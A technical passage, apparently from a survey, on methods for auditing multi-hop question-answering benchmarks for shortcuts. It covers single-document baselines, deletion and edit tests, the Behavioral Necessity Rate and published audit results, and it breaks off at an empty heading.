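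Chen and Durrett also tested a solver that was given the question and the answer options but no documents. It scored 60% on WikiHop, five points below the best published system in their comparison. On a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA it scored 68%, while models trained on the same format with the documents scored only 69% and 70%. They recommend having solvers extract answers from the text instead of choosing from options. An auditor who has to use multiple choice also needs the no-document score, to avoid mistaking the effect of clues in the options for evidence that one document is enough.

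### Splitting the evidence in two

A single-hop solver tests whether questions can be answered from one document. In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues devised a test that runs on the full model instead, to find out how much of its score could come from disconnected reasoning. For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the model answers twice, with a different one removed each time and the irrelevant paragraphs left in. The auditor keeps the more confident answer. If it is right, the model can reach the answer without ever seeing both supporting paragraphs together.

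With more supporting documents, the auditor tries every way of dividing them into two groups and counts the question as open to disconnected reasoning if any division works. The Orrin Tower question has three supporting documents and so three divisions. The shortcut shows up when the Dunmere article is separated from the other two. In general, *k* documents allow *2^(k−1) − 1* divisions, so a four-document question has seven.

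The researchers applied this test to XLNet, a strong model from 2019, on HotpotQA. XLNet's F1 was 71.9, but only 17.5 points remained after they subtracted what it could score with divided evidence. A much simpler, older network had about the same amount left. On a stricter measure that also required identifying the supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the older network, but only 3 of those points came from connecting paragraphs. As a check, the researchers also tested a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored nearly the same with divided evidence as with all of it.

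Asking a model to identify its evidence doesn't rule out shortcuts. For example, one question asks about a country that became independent when the Cold War started. A model can find the only paragraph about the start of the Cold War, separately find the only one about a country gaining independence, and return both without checking that the years match. When XLNet was trained on divided evidence, it identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of up to 91.

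The 17.5 probably underestimates how much connecting XLNet did, because a model that can answer from divided evidence may still connect the paragraphs when it has both. The paper also concedes that the test unfairly penalizes a model that fills in the missing fact from memory and then connects it properly. This was a small problem for XLNet but is a large one for current models, which know far more. A model that remembers that Calloway designed Orrin Tower can follow the entire chain without the document about the tower. *FactCG* (2025) adapted the test to models that check claims against documents.

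### How MuSiQue filtered out single-hop questions

A year later, Trivedi and colleagues used the same idea in MuSiQue's filter, which hid the earlier answer from each later sub-question. For Orrin Tower, "Which river runs through Dunmere?" would become "Which river runs through ___?" They gave such questions to Longformer, a trained reading model, with the right paragraph and nine others. They discarded the pair of sub-questions if the model's answer had an F1 above 75, or above 25 if the model had also picked out exactly the right paragraph. In a separate check, they dropped opening questions that the model could answer without any paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the later questions survived, compared with 74.5% of the opening ones.

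The table gives F1 scores for a solver that reads one paragraph and for a Longformer that reads all of them. The last two rows show the scores after the researchers rebuilt MuSiQue without one of its safeguards.

| Dataset | One paragraph | All paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60.1 | 72.9 | 12.8 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 42.3 | 10.3 |
| MuSiQue without the filter | 59.2 | 60.6 | 1.4 |
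| MuSiQue with a random split into training and test questions | 85.1 | 87.3 | 2.2 |

Without the filter, a model gained almost nothing from reading more than one paragraph. Keeping the training and test questions apart mattered just as much, because with a random split a solver could score 69.5 from the paragraphs without seeing the question.

The comparison with older datasets is less impressive. The paper emphasizes that the single-paragraph solver scored 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA (64.8) or 2WikiMultiHopQA. But MuSiQue is harder for every model, and reading all the paragraphs helped about as much on MuSiQue (18 points) as on 2WikiMultiHopQA (20 points), using the best model on each dataset. Neither result gives much support to Ho and colleagues' conclusion that 2WikiMultiHopQA, their dataset, "ensures multi-hop reasoning".

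Increasing the number of paragraphs from 10 to 20 by adding irrelevant ones also had a mixed effect. The score of the model that read everything fell from 54 to 42, while the single-paragraph solver's score rose from 28 to 32, so the advantage of reading everything shrank from 26 points to 10. The paper concludes that 20 paragraphs make the dataset harder and less open to cheating, but the additional text mostly made long documents harder to read.

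Breaking scores down by number of hops gives another clue without further experiments. The Longformer that read everything scored about 42 regardless of question length, while a system that answered one sub-question at a time dropped from 58 on two-hop questions to 28 on four-hop ones. One would expect a flat score from a model that skips straight to the last hop.

The filter missed some questions. When the researchers ran it again on the finished dataset, 21% of the later questions failed. Tao and colleagues have since audited MuSiQue with current models by removing the evidence for individual hops. Having someone judge the questions is cheaper than running a solver. *Omanic* (2026) instructs reviewers to give a question a lower rating if its final segment makes the answer obvious. But a reviewer who has just read the intended chain may not notice that the question can be answered without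 it.

MuSiQue also has a stricter version, which pairs each question with a copy that lacks some of the evidence. A model gets credit only if it recognizes which copy is answerable. The single-paragraph solver scored 2.3 on this version, and the best full model scored 34.8. The solver's low score was almost guaranteed, because a solver that sees one paragraph cannot tell whether another is missing. *ChainCheck* (2026) reports that even near-perfect scores on judging whether evidence is sufficient can hide sensitivity to how the test was constructed.

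### Right on the question, wrong on its parts

For the converse test, the auditor takes questions that a model answered correctly and asks it about each hop separately, as in the closed-book version, but gives it the documents. A wrong answer to an earlier hop suggests that the model took a shortcut, but correct answers to every hop don't rule one out.

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested three leading systems on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and their sub-questions. Software split each question in two, and annotators corrected the results and discarded questions that did not need several hops. One system correctly answered 1999 when asked in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. When asked for the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

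The systems failed at least one part of 50% to 60% of the questions they got right. This overstates the problem, because "City of Angels" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "City of Angels (film)". With a more lenient comparison, the range is 38% to 49%.

Only some of those failures look like shortcuts. In 22% to 25% of their correct answers, depending on the system, the systems got the bridge entity wrong and the last part right, as would happen if they skipped a hop. In the remaining failures, they got the last part wrong, although its answer is the same as the answer to the full question. A system that jumps to the last hop should do well on that part. These systems had trained on long, complicated questions, so they may just handle short ones poorly. About a quarter is therefore a more reasonable estimate of how many correct answers show signs of a shortcut.

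Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, tried the test on models that write their answers instead of copying them from a text. They gave a model called RAG multi-hop questions along with the relevant passages. It got 76% of the opening parts right, 61% of the later parts and 61% of the full questions. If full questions required both parts and failures were independent, it would have answered only about 47% of them correctly. Failures are rarely independent, because when one part is easy for a model, the other often is too, so this is weaker evidence than the mismatched answers in HotpotQA.

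### Testing questions before a model trains on them

Developers of search agents need large numbers of multi-hop questions for training, and some have a model write them. One such method, Dr. Zero, rewards the question writer for producing questions that are difficult for the current agent. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, reproduced the method with two small models and found that most of the questions were not multi-hop. Each model wrote about 20,000 questions labeled as two to four hops. One model almost never ran a search while writing them, and the other skipped searching 85% of the time. The answer already appeared in the seed passage, the text the writer started from, for 96% of one model's questions and 84% of the other's.

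The hop label recorded only how many hops the writer had been told to produce, so a question could be labeled multi-hop even if one passage contained the answer. One question labeled three-hop asks for the fundamental group of a topological group, and the seed passage states that the fundamental group is abelian. Another, labeled four-hop, asks on which beach an Australian battalion landed, and the seed passage contains the answer, Red Beach.

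A passage can contain the answer's words without answering the question. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checked 6,404 hops from MuSiQue. Based on word matching, the retrieved passages appeared to contain the needed fact for 59.8% of the hops, but a language model judged only 49.1% answerable. The figures of 96% and 84% are therefore probably a little high.

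Dr. Free replaces the reward for difficulty with a comparison. It starts from a chain of linked facts in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and relations, with a passage for each entity. After the writer has produced a question, a fixed model calculates how likely the correct answer is given different pieces of text. The measure, *ℓ*, is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token (roughly, each piece of a word) of the answer. The gain is

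*g = ℓ(all passages) − the highest ℓ among the shortcuts*

The shortcuts are no text, the seed passage alone, the results of a single search, and each passage in the chain on its own. A question earns this part of the reward only if the gain is positive, and larger gains earn more, up to a limit of 3.

Suppose the model gives "Tarrow" a probability of 0.9 with all three Orrin Tower documents, 0.6 with the Dunmere article alone, and less than 0.6 with any other shortcut. If the name is a single token, the gain is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.6, about 0.4, and the reward is modest. If the probability with the Dunmere article alone were 0.95, the gain would be negative and the reward would be zero.

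A very large gain can disappear once the comparison includes the right shortcut. Qian and colleagues give two examples from the questions they generated. For a chain from Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence, the gain was +1.42 without the seed passage in the comparison and −0.95 with it. The negative gain means that the seed passage alone made each token of the answer about 2.6 times as likely as the full evidence did. For a chain from Hypatima to the Macquarie River, the gain was +9.75 without the single-passage comparisons and −0.12 with them.

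The 2019 baseline by Min and colleagues compared paragraphs with one another, so seven articles about other riverside towns would have largely protected the Orrin Tower question. Dr. Free tests each passage alone, and the Dunmere article mentions only one river, so the question would look weak whatever other documents the benchmark supplied. This strictness suits a training pipeline that can discard questions with little loss, but it might lead a benchmark maker to throw away good ones.

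To check the results, the researchers had GPT-4o judge 100 two-hop and three-hop questions from each method. The table shows the percentage the judge could answer by each route.

| Questions from | No text | Seed passage | One search | A single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17 | 81 | 65 | 88 |
| Knowledge graph, reward for difficulty | 48 | 20 | 45 | 51 |
| Dr. Free | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

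Starting from a knowledge graph moved most answers out of the seed passage, but nearly half of the resulting questions were answerable from memory. Dr. Free did well on all four routes, as expected, since its reward penalizes them. The judge also had to abstain unless the text it was given supported a unique answer. Given only the Dunmere article, a judge following this rule would abstain on the Orrin Tower question, while a model required to answer would correctly guess "the Tarrow". So the 5% figure for single passages probably misses some questions that are easy to guess.

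One of the paper's sample questions shows how a shortcut can remain. It asks which country is home to the island where the Abruka rear lighthouse is located. The island is called Abruka, so anyone who knows or looks up that Abruka is in Estonia can answer without finding out where the lighthouse is.

The training results suggest that leaving out some of the comparisons can do harm. Agents based on a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5% across seven benchmarks after training with Dr. Free, and 34.3% when the reward was for difficulty instead. The average fell to 31.6% without the seed-passage comparison and to 32.1% without the single-passage comparisons. Presumably, the writer learned to produce questions with whichever shortcut the reward no longer penalized. Each of these figures comes from one training run, but three full Dr. Free runs differed by only about one point. *Robustifying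 Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used a similar signal, the change in a model's confidence when sentences are added or removed, to train models to notice missing evidence.

### Shortcuts through two documents

A question can pass the single-hop test and still have a shortcut. Suppose a question asks for the length of the river that runs through the birthplace of Orrin Tower's architect, and the documents include articles on the Tarrow and several other rivers, all with their lengths. No single document is enough, because a model can't tell from it which river the question is about. But if the architect's birthplace, Dunmere, is the only town in the documents with a river, a model can use the Dunmere article to identify the Tarrow and then look up its length. It needs only two of the four supporting documents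 and can ignore the ones on the tower and its architect.

Neither the single-paragraph solver nor Dr. Free tests whether two documents are enough to answer a question. The divided-evidence test does, because it tries every combination that leaves out at least one document, but that takes 14 runs for a four-document question. An auditor can usually manage with four runs, each leaving out one document. If two documents are enough, any three that include them should be too, unless the extra text makes the model answer incorrectly.

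### Rerunning the baseline with current models

The single-paragraph scores of 67 on HotpotQA and 32 on MuSiQue come from solvers built on BERT and Longformer. A current model restricted to one document could score higher, because it reads more carefully and can fill in missing facts from memory. It could also score lower, because the older solvers had trained on thousands of questions from the same benchmark and had learned its patterns, such as which kinds of paragraph tend to hold the answers. A current model given only a prompt may decline to answer because the Dunmere article doesn't mention the tower. The auditor should therefore tell it to guess when a document contains a plausible answer, and use the same model for the baseline as for the main evaluation.

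The rerun takes little compute for small document sets, because ten runs with one document each process about as much text as one run with all ten. For a collection the size of BrowseComp-Plus, the auditor has to limit the rerun to the supporting documents and a sample of the most similar others. This leaves out some competing documents, which makes shortcuts look more common than they are.

The main complication is that models can answer some questions from memory. Suppose a model answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly from single documents, and also answers 280 of those correctly closed-book. Only the other 340 are evidence that a single document supplied what the model needed. Even for some of those, the model may have followed the whole chain, recalling who designed Orrin Tower and where she was born and using the article only for the river. Asking about each hop closed-book helps identify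 these cases. Using invented material avoids most of them. *NeoQA* (2025) uses generated news events to test whether models decline to answer when the evidence for the bridge entity or the answer is missing.

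## Removing the evidence for each hop

Even when no single document is enough to answer a question, a model may be able to skip one of the hops. Counterfactual ablation can find such hops. In its simplest form, the deletion test, the auditor removes the evidence for one hop, asks the same question again, and checks whether the model still gets it right.

The full procedure takes seven runs for the Orrin Tower question. The model first answers with all ten documents. If it names the Tarrow, the auditor asks three more times, with only one document deleted each time: first the one about the tower, then Calloway's biography, then the article on Dunmere. Each of these three runs has a *control*, in which the auditor instead deletes about the same amount of irrelevant text, such as part of the sculptor's life. If the model fails without the biography but passes the control, the biography probably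 contained something the model needed. If it fails both, its answers may just be unstable.

An auditor who only wants to measure dependence can skip the other six runs when the model gets the question wrong with all ten documents.

The auditor has to judge how much text to delete. If the auditor deletes only the sentence that gives Calloway's birthplace, the biography may still mention her schooldays in Dunmere. Deleting the whole biography avoids this but could remove evidence for another hop. In their audit of existing benchmarks, Tao and colleagues deleted a whole paragraph for each hop in MuSiQue. In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they deleted only the sentences marked as evidence in one article.

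### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Tao and colleagues summarize the results of these deletions in one number, the *Behavioral Necessity Rate* (BNR). It is the average share of hops whose removal makes the answer wrong, among the questions that the model answers correctly with full evidence. Suppose there are *n* such questions. If the first has *h₁* hops and the model fails *b₁* of the deletions, and so on for the others, then

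*BNR = (b₁/h₁ + b₂/h₂ + … + bₙ/hₙ) / n*

For example, a model gets two questions right with full evidence. One has two hops, and the model fails both deletions, so the question's share is 100%. The other has four hops, and the model fails one of the four deletions, so its share is 25%. The BNR is the average of the two shares, 62.5%. Pooling all six deletions would give three failures out of six, or 50%.

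The pooled figure is lower because the four-hop question contributes twice as many deletions as the two-hop one. In a larger benchmark, questions with very long chains could dominate the pooled figure. Averaging within each question first gives every question the same weight, as ordinary accuracy does.

Because BNR is an average, a score of 50% on two-hop questions could mean that the model needs exactly one hop of every question, or that it needs both hops of half the questions and neither hop of the rest. Only the second case includes questions that test the whole chain. Auditors should therefore also report the share of correctly answered questions where every deletion caused a failure.

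### An audit of five benchmarks

In an audit published in September 2026, Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other benchmarks. Two of those four, FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors, are adversarial versions of MuSiQue and HotpotQA, with added text that leads to wrong answers. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

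| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full evidence | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Skipped hops alone can't explain HotpotQA's low average of 16.6%. Each question has two supporting articles, so a question that the models get wrong after even one deletion scores at least 50%. So at most a third of the questions they first answered correctly can have gone wrong after a deletion. On the rest, the models still answered correctly whichever article lost its supporting sentences. A model that only skipped the first hop would still need the evidence for the last one, so on these questions the models must have remembered the answer, found it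 in the remaining text or guessed it, which is easy on comparison questions.

The result on MuSiQue was similar. Given the audit's mix of two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions, BNR would be about 41% if the models always failed without the last paragraph but never without one of the others. It was 27.4%, so the models often gave the right answer even without the paragraph that was supposed to contain it.

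MuSiQue has a higher BNR than HotpotQA, but this is only weak evidence that it has fewer shortcuts, because the researchers deleted whole paragraphs from MuSiQue and only certain sentences from HotpotQA.

The adversarial sets have higher BNRs, probably because the deletions left their false chains intact. A model missing part of the correct chain can still follow a complete false one. Some of the failures on FalseCoTQA may also reflect unstable answers, since deleting an irrelevant paragraph lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 63.0% to 55.8%.

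Control accuracy can stay steady even when individual answers change, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. It is fairer to compare only the questions that the model first got right. On MuSiQue, the models kept about 97% of those answers after a control deletion and 75% after losing a hop's paragraph, so instability could account for roughly 3 of the 25 points lost. Most of the audit used one run per condition, so a repeat audit would benefit from several.

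The lowest BNRs, between 6.6% and 8.1%, came from 81 selected FRAMES questions. The models answered about 98% of these correctly with full evidence. FRAMES doesn't mark its hops, so Tao and colleagues had a model reconstruct each chain and quote the evidence for each step. They deleted the quoted text and other passages where the linked names appeared together, but kept the rest of the article. A long Wikipedia article can easily contain other clues to the same fact, and the models may already have known many of the answers. The low BNRs therefore show that the models rarely needed the quoted passages, but don't establish that they skipped more than 90% of the hops.

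When nobody has mapped the hops, an auditor can delete text at random as a rough first check. Tao and colleagues did this with 100 questions from LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. They removed a continuous fifth of the text, three times, choosing a different section each time. If each question depended on one short passage, about 51% of the right answers should survive all three deletions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Between 75% and 82% did, depending on the model, though some of these were probably lucky guesses. The same deletions lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points on Loong, which also uses long documents, so document length alone doesn't explain the small effect on LongBench v2.

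### Deletion as a filter for new questions

Benchmark makers can run the deletion test before release and keep only the questions that pass. *Demystifying deep search* describes how researchers did this for the WebDetective benchmark. They started with simple questions, each about the subject of one Wikipedia article and answered by the subject of another. A program then found the shortest path of links between the two articles, ignoring any direct link, and extracted the sentence containing each link. For the question about Kane Cornes's father, the path runs from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband, Graham Cornes.

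Most paths between two Wikipedia articles have nothing to do with the question, so the researchers used a model, Qwen-3-235B, to run three checks:

1. Without any evidence, the model must not give the right answer.
2. With the whole chain, it must give the right answer.
3. With any one sentence of the chain missing, it must not give the right answer.

A three-hop question takes five runs. If it passes, its BNR is 100% for that model, at least in those runs.

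The second check can remove many questions by itself. The model that wrote the questions for *NeoQA* failed to answer 42.5% of them from the facts it had chosen as evidence, and the researchers discarded those questions.

Human reviewers read about 450 WebDetective questions that had passed all three checks and kept only 200. Some chains had logical gaps or didn't address the question, and some questions hinted at the intermediate steps. A model may name Graham Cornes because the chain ends with his name, even if the chain doesn't establish that he is Kane's father. The checks also used only the extracted sentences, while the full articles may offer other routes to the answer. WebDetective therefore hides some names in its articles when it tests agents.

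Some bad questions also pass by luck. Suppose a model can still answer a three-hop question 30% of the time after any one deletion. If the auditor runs the model once per deletion, it will fail all three times about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the question will pass the third check. If the auditor runs the model three times per deletion and requires it to fail every time, the chance of passing falls to about 4%.

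Other benchmark makers use looser filters. *InSight-doc* (2026) creates questions that combine two to four tables or figures from a scientific paper. It removes one group of evidence at a time and requires the answer to become wrong or uncertain. *UTILMEM* (2026), which tests memory of long conversations, removes about half of the relevant sessions in two random batches. It keeps a question if two judge models agree that the answer got worse after each batch was removed. A question written to need six sessions could pass this filter while needing only two, if each batch included one of those two. So the paper claims only that the answers are sensitive to the removals it sampled.

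A question can pass this test with one model and fail it with a stronger one, because the stronger model has memorized more facts and makes better use of partial evidence. Qwen may be unable to name Kane's father without the sentence about Nicole. But a newer model that has memorized that Graham Cornes is Chad's father needs only the sentence about Kane and Chad being brothers.

Filters based on memory go out of date in the same way. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark about old US Treasury bulletins, removed questions that leading models could answer from memory. Later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could still answer a few of the rest, though fewer than 5%. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a benchmark on French tax law, drops a question if any of the eleven models it evaluates states the right value without documents in at least one of four tries. Applying the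 same rule to the deletion checks would make a benchmark much harder to pass by accident, but someone would have to repeat the checks for each new model.

### Facts that appear in more than one place

Suppose Calloway's biography and a town guide both state that she was born in Dunmere. If the auditor deletes either document alone, the model can find her birthplace in the other and answer correctly, so the hop looks unnecessary. But the model may still need to know her birthplace and fail if both documents are missing.

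Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long PDF documents, where a chart and a sentence often give the same figure. They first covered only the evidence marked in the benchmark, then every place they had found that stated the same fact. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not the second. A test that covered only the marked evidence would have missed the model's dependence on the fact in those cases.

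The researchers chose these questions because a needed fact appeared twice, and each percentage comes from only 25 to 32 correct answers. The results show how misleading the test can be when a fact is duplicated, but not how common the problem is. To estimate how common it is, Yuan and colleagues examined a separate sample from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long documents. About a fifth of the questions had a copy of a needed fact outside the marked evidence, or nearly a third after a correction for copies that the annotation had probably missed. In this sample and an earlier one combined, they found copies for 54% of the questions about financial reports but only 4% of those about tutorial slides.

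The remedy is to delete all the copies together, but they can be hard to find. Searching for a key number or phrase finds most of them, along with a lot of unrelated text, because a figure such as "41%" can mean different things on different pages. Yuan and colleagues had a model check whether each candidate passage stated the same fact. The model found only about half of the pages with copies, but deleting what it found had 78% of the additional effect of deleting every known copy. The simple search removed the answers at least as well, but it covered three times as much of the page.

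With only ten documents, the auditor can test each one instead of searching for copies of the fact. If the model still answers correctly without the biography, the auditor can delete the biography together with each of the other nine documents in turn. This takes nine more runs for the hop and finds any single document that can replace the biography. If two other documents each repeat the fact, the auditor has to delete all three at once.

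Someone still has to read the document that made the difference, because the deletion results can be the same for a copy of the evidence and a shortcut. In both cases, the model can pass when one document is missing and fail when both are. If a guide says Calloway was born in Dunmere, it is a copy, and the model still has to get from Dunmere to the river. A leaflet that says she grew up beside the Tarrow is a shortcut because it lets the model skip a hop.

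*Jevidence* (2026) offers another way to find evidence that single deletions miss. It trains a model on the results of single deletions, and the model matches human-marked evidence better than those deletions do, even when the evidence is redundant. The model could help an auditor find copies, but it cannot replace the deletion test, because it identifies the marked evidence even on questions that the answering model could get right without the document, and an audit is supposed to flag those questions.

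Deletion filters can also change the mix of questions in a benchmark. Yuan and colleagues looked at DocAttriBench, whose makers identified evidence by covering one part of a page at a time and filtered out ambiguous cases. Of the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues had checked, the benchmark kept 68% of those without copies of the evidence, but only 37% of those with copies. They didn't have the filtering records, so something other than the filter may have caused part of the difference. If the filter did cause it, benchmarks built this way will contain too few questions about documents with repeated information, such as financial reports.

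### Gaps that the model fills from memory

Even if every copy of the evidence is deleted, the model may have memorized the missing fact. It can then still follow the whole chain, but BNR counts the hop as unnecessary because the model still reaches the answer. A low BNR therefore doesn't prove that the model did no multi-hop reasoning.

Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, tested how much this matters. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, MuSiQue questions with and without the document for the first hop. They also gave it the first-hop question alone, without documents, to check whether it had learned the fact in training. The table shows the percentage of full questions it answered correctly when allowed to write out its reasoning.

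| Question length | First-hop fact | All documents | First document removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | Not known | 40.3 | 14.8 |
| Two hops | Known | 40.2 | 30.0 |
| Three hops | Not known | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Three hops | Known | 30.8 | 39.7 |
| Four hops | Not known | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Four hops | Known | 20.7 | 23.9 |

On two-hop questions, removing the first hop's document lowered accuracy by about 25 points when the model didn't know the fact and by 10 when it did, presumably because it could fill the gap from memory. On four-hop questions, accuracy didn't change even when the model didn't know the fact, so it probably reached the answer without the first hop. The rise from 30.8% to 39.7% is harder to explain. Removing a document may have made the rest easier to read, or the group may have been small enough for chance to matter.

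If a model still reaches the answer after the evidence for any hop is deleted, an auditor can ask it about the missing fact in a separate closed-book question. *Demystifying deep search* does something similar when scoring agents. If an agent never found a piece of evidence, the paper's method tests the agent's model on that evidence with a fill-in-the-blank question, such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___?"

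A model that doesn't know the missing fact probably took another route, while one that does may have filled the gap or taken a shortcut. Suppose a model's answers survive 700 of 1,000 deletions, and it knows the missing fact in 500 of those cases. The auditor can then say that it bypassed the hop in at least 200 cases and at most 700. A closed-book run on the full question can narrow the range. If the model can't name the river without documents, direct recall is unlikely, and it more likely filled the gap.

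Using invented material removes most of this ambiguity. In *NeoQA*, a model that answers correctly after a deletion must have used the remaining text or guessed. Each question has seven options, including one for insufficient evidence. That option becomes correct when a necessary fact is missing, but the paper reports that models often choose another.

### Models that decline to answer

BNR counts a refusal as a failure. If a model replies that the documents don't give Calloway's birthplace, the auditor records that the model needed the biography. But the same model might have named the Tarrow if it had been willing to guess.

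How often a model refuses depends heavily on its training. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model in several ways. One version saw only questions with enough evidence, and it never declined to answer when evidence was missing. Another was trained to recognize insufficient evidence, and it declined 93.4% of the time. The second version would almost certainly have a much higher BNR, even if both could find the same shortcuts.

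In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Claude declined more often than Gemini and GPT when the documents were insufficient, and it gave fewer right answers. Differences in BNR between models like these could reflect their caution more than their reasoning.

A refusal can still be useful evidence. If it cites the missing birthplace, the model has identified a link it needs, as a model following the chain should. But the refusal doesn't show that the question is free of shortcuts, because a model that refuses less often could still pick the only river in the documents. WebDetective's third check has the same problem, since a question can pass just because the filter model refused to answer.

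Auditors should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers, then repeat the test with an instruction to guess. The run with full evidence needs the same instruction. Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions correctly, and the 200 deletions produce 100 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 60 refusals. Its BNR is 50%. Now suppose that, when told to guess, the model still answers all 100 questions correctly with full evidence, but 45 of the 60 refusals become right answers. If the other results stay the same, its BNR falls to 27.5%. The lower figure better indicates how often the benchmark allows shortcuts, while the higher one describes the model's behavior under its usual instructions.

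## Changing the evidence and adding competing chains

Models often refuse to answer after a deletion because the documents may no longer contain an answer. In the second form of counterfactual ablation, the auditor changes the evidence for a hop instead of removing it, so the question has a new answer. A model that switches to the new answer has almost certainly used the changed fact.

### Editing one hop

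For the Orrin Tower question, the auditor first replaces one of the irrelevant documents with an article on another town, Skelby, which lies on the river Vesk. The model answers the question with this set, and the right answer is still the Tarrow. The auditor then changes Calloway's birthplace in her biography from Dunmere to Skelby, which makes the Vesk the right answer, and asks again.

The table compares this edit with deleting the biography from the original ten documents.

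| Solver | Biography deleted | Birthplace changed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the chain in the documents | No answer, or a guess | The Vesk |
| Recalls that the river is the Tarrow | The Tarrow | The Tarrow |
| Picks the only river mentioned | The Tarrow | Either river, since there are now two |

The Dunmere article has to stay in the set. If the auditor replaced it with the Skelby article, the Vesk would be the only river mentioned, and a solver that picks the only river would seem to have followed the chain. With both articles present in both runs, a solver that ignores the biography has no basis for changing its answer. If it picks a river at random each time, it gets both runs right only one time in four.

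Editing also helps when a model can supply a missing fact from memory. If a model has memorized Calloway's birthplace but answers "the Vesk" after the edit, it took the birthplace from the text. Editing therefore shows whether a model uses a document it has been given, whereas deletion shows only whether it can answer without that document.

Each edit tests one hop. A model could answer "the Vesk" without reading about the tower, because Calloway may be the only architect in the set. To test the hop from tower to architect, the auditor changes the architect's name in the tower document to Tomas Rell and adds a biography of Rell that gives Skelby as his birthplace. The last hop needs only a new river name in the Dunmere article. In total, the three edits require two extra documents, which stay in the set for every run. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a similar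 design, with questions about made-up words. Its list of facts already includes those needed to continue from each altered hop, so every edit has a definite new answer.

Edits take more work than deletions because someone has to write them and check that they make sense. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) changed one claim in a passage and kept the title and all unrelated content. Of 7,276 targets from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, 71% yielded an edit that passed the paper's checks. The checks also covered the reasoning written for each version, so some rejected edits may have been sound.

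An auditor who edits a fact has to change every copy of it. If the Dunmere article still lists Calloway among the town's famous natives, it contradicts the edited biography, and a careful reader could defend either river as the answer.

### When the model doesn't believe the edit

Most benchmark questions are about real people and places, so an edit often contradicts something the model learned in training. For example, a model that has learned that Thom Yorke sings in Radiohead may reject an edited document that names a different singer and give its original answer. This looks like a shortcut even if the model read every document and followed the chain.

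How often models keep their remembered answer after the evidence is changed seems to depend on how convincing the change is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent evidence for a false answer, models followed it 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, although the experiments also used models from different generations.

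Disbelief may be a small problem for current models. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models write text from true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Its main judge, Kimi K3, rated the texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With a different judge model, the gap was three to four times as large, which is still small. But restating a false fact is easier than reasoning from it, so the effect on multi-hop questions could be larger.

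An auditor can check for disbelief by giving the model the same documents and asking only about the edited hop. If the model answers that Calloway was born in Dunmere, it has rejected or overlooked the edit. If it answers Skelby but still gives "the Tarrow" for the full question, a shortcut is more likely.

### Adding documents that contradict the shortcut

Another approach keeps the right answer but adds evidence that leads a solver using a shortcut to a wrong one. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tried this on HotpotQA. They read 50 questions that involved a bridge entity and found that 26 allowed a solver to skip the first hop by matching words. In one, the solver must find what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted to be in 1992 by the IFFHS, a football statistics organization. A solver can find "World's Best Goalkeeper" by searching for "voted",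 "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father.

To block this shortcut, a program copied the document containing the answer and changed the answer to something similar, such as "World's Best Defender". It also replaced the title and any mention of the bridge entity, so that the copy was about someone else and the original answer remained correct. Since an unfamiliar title could reveal which document was the copy, the program added a real document with the same title. The new documents replaced irrelevant ones, so the total number stayed the same.

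Adding four such copies for each document containing the answer lowered the exact-match score of a model with no special multi-hop design from 42% to 27%. When a right answer became wrong, the new answer included text from an added document 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the model had been matching words. Training on similar documents raised its score on the altered questions to 38%.

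The method can't repair a question that a single document answers completely. For example, one question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. The article on *The Babadook* says that it was her debut and names the producers, so any document that misled a solver would have to state something false.

### Complete false chains

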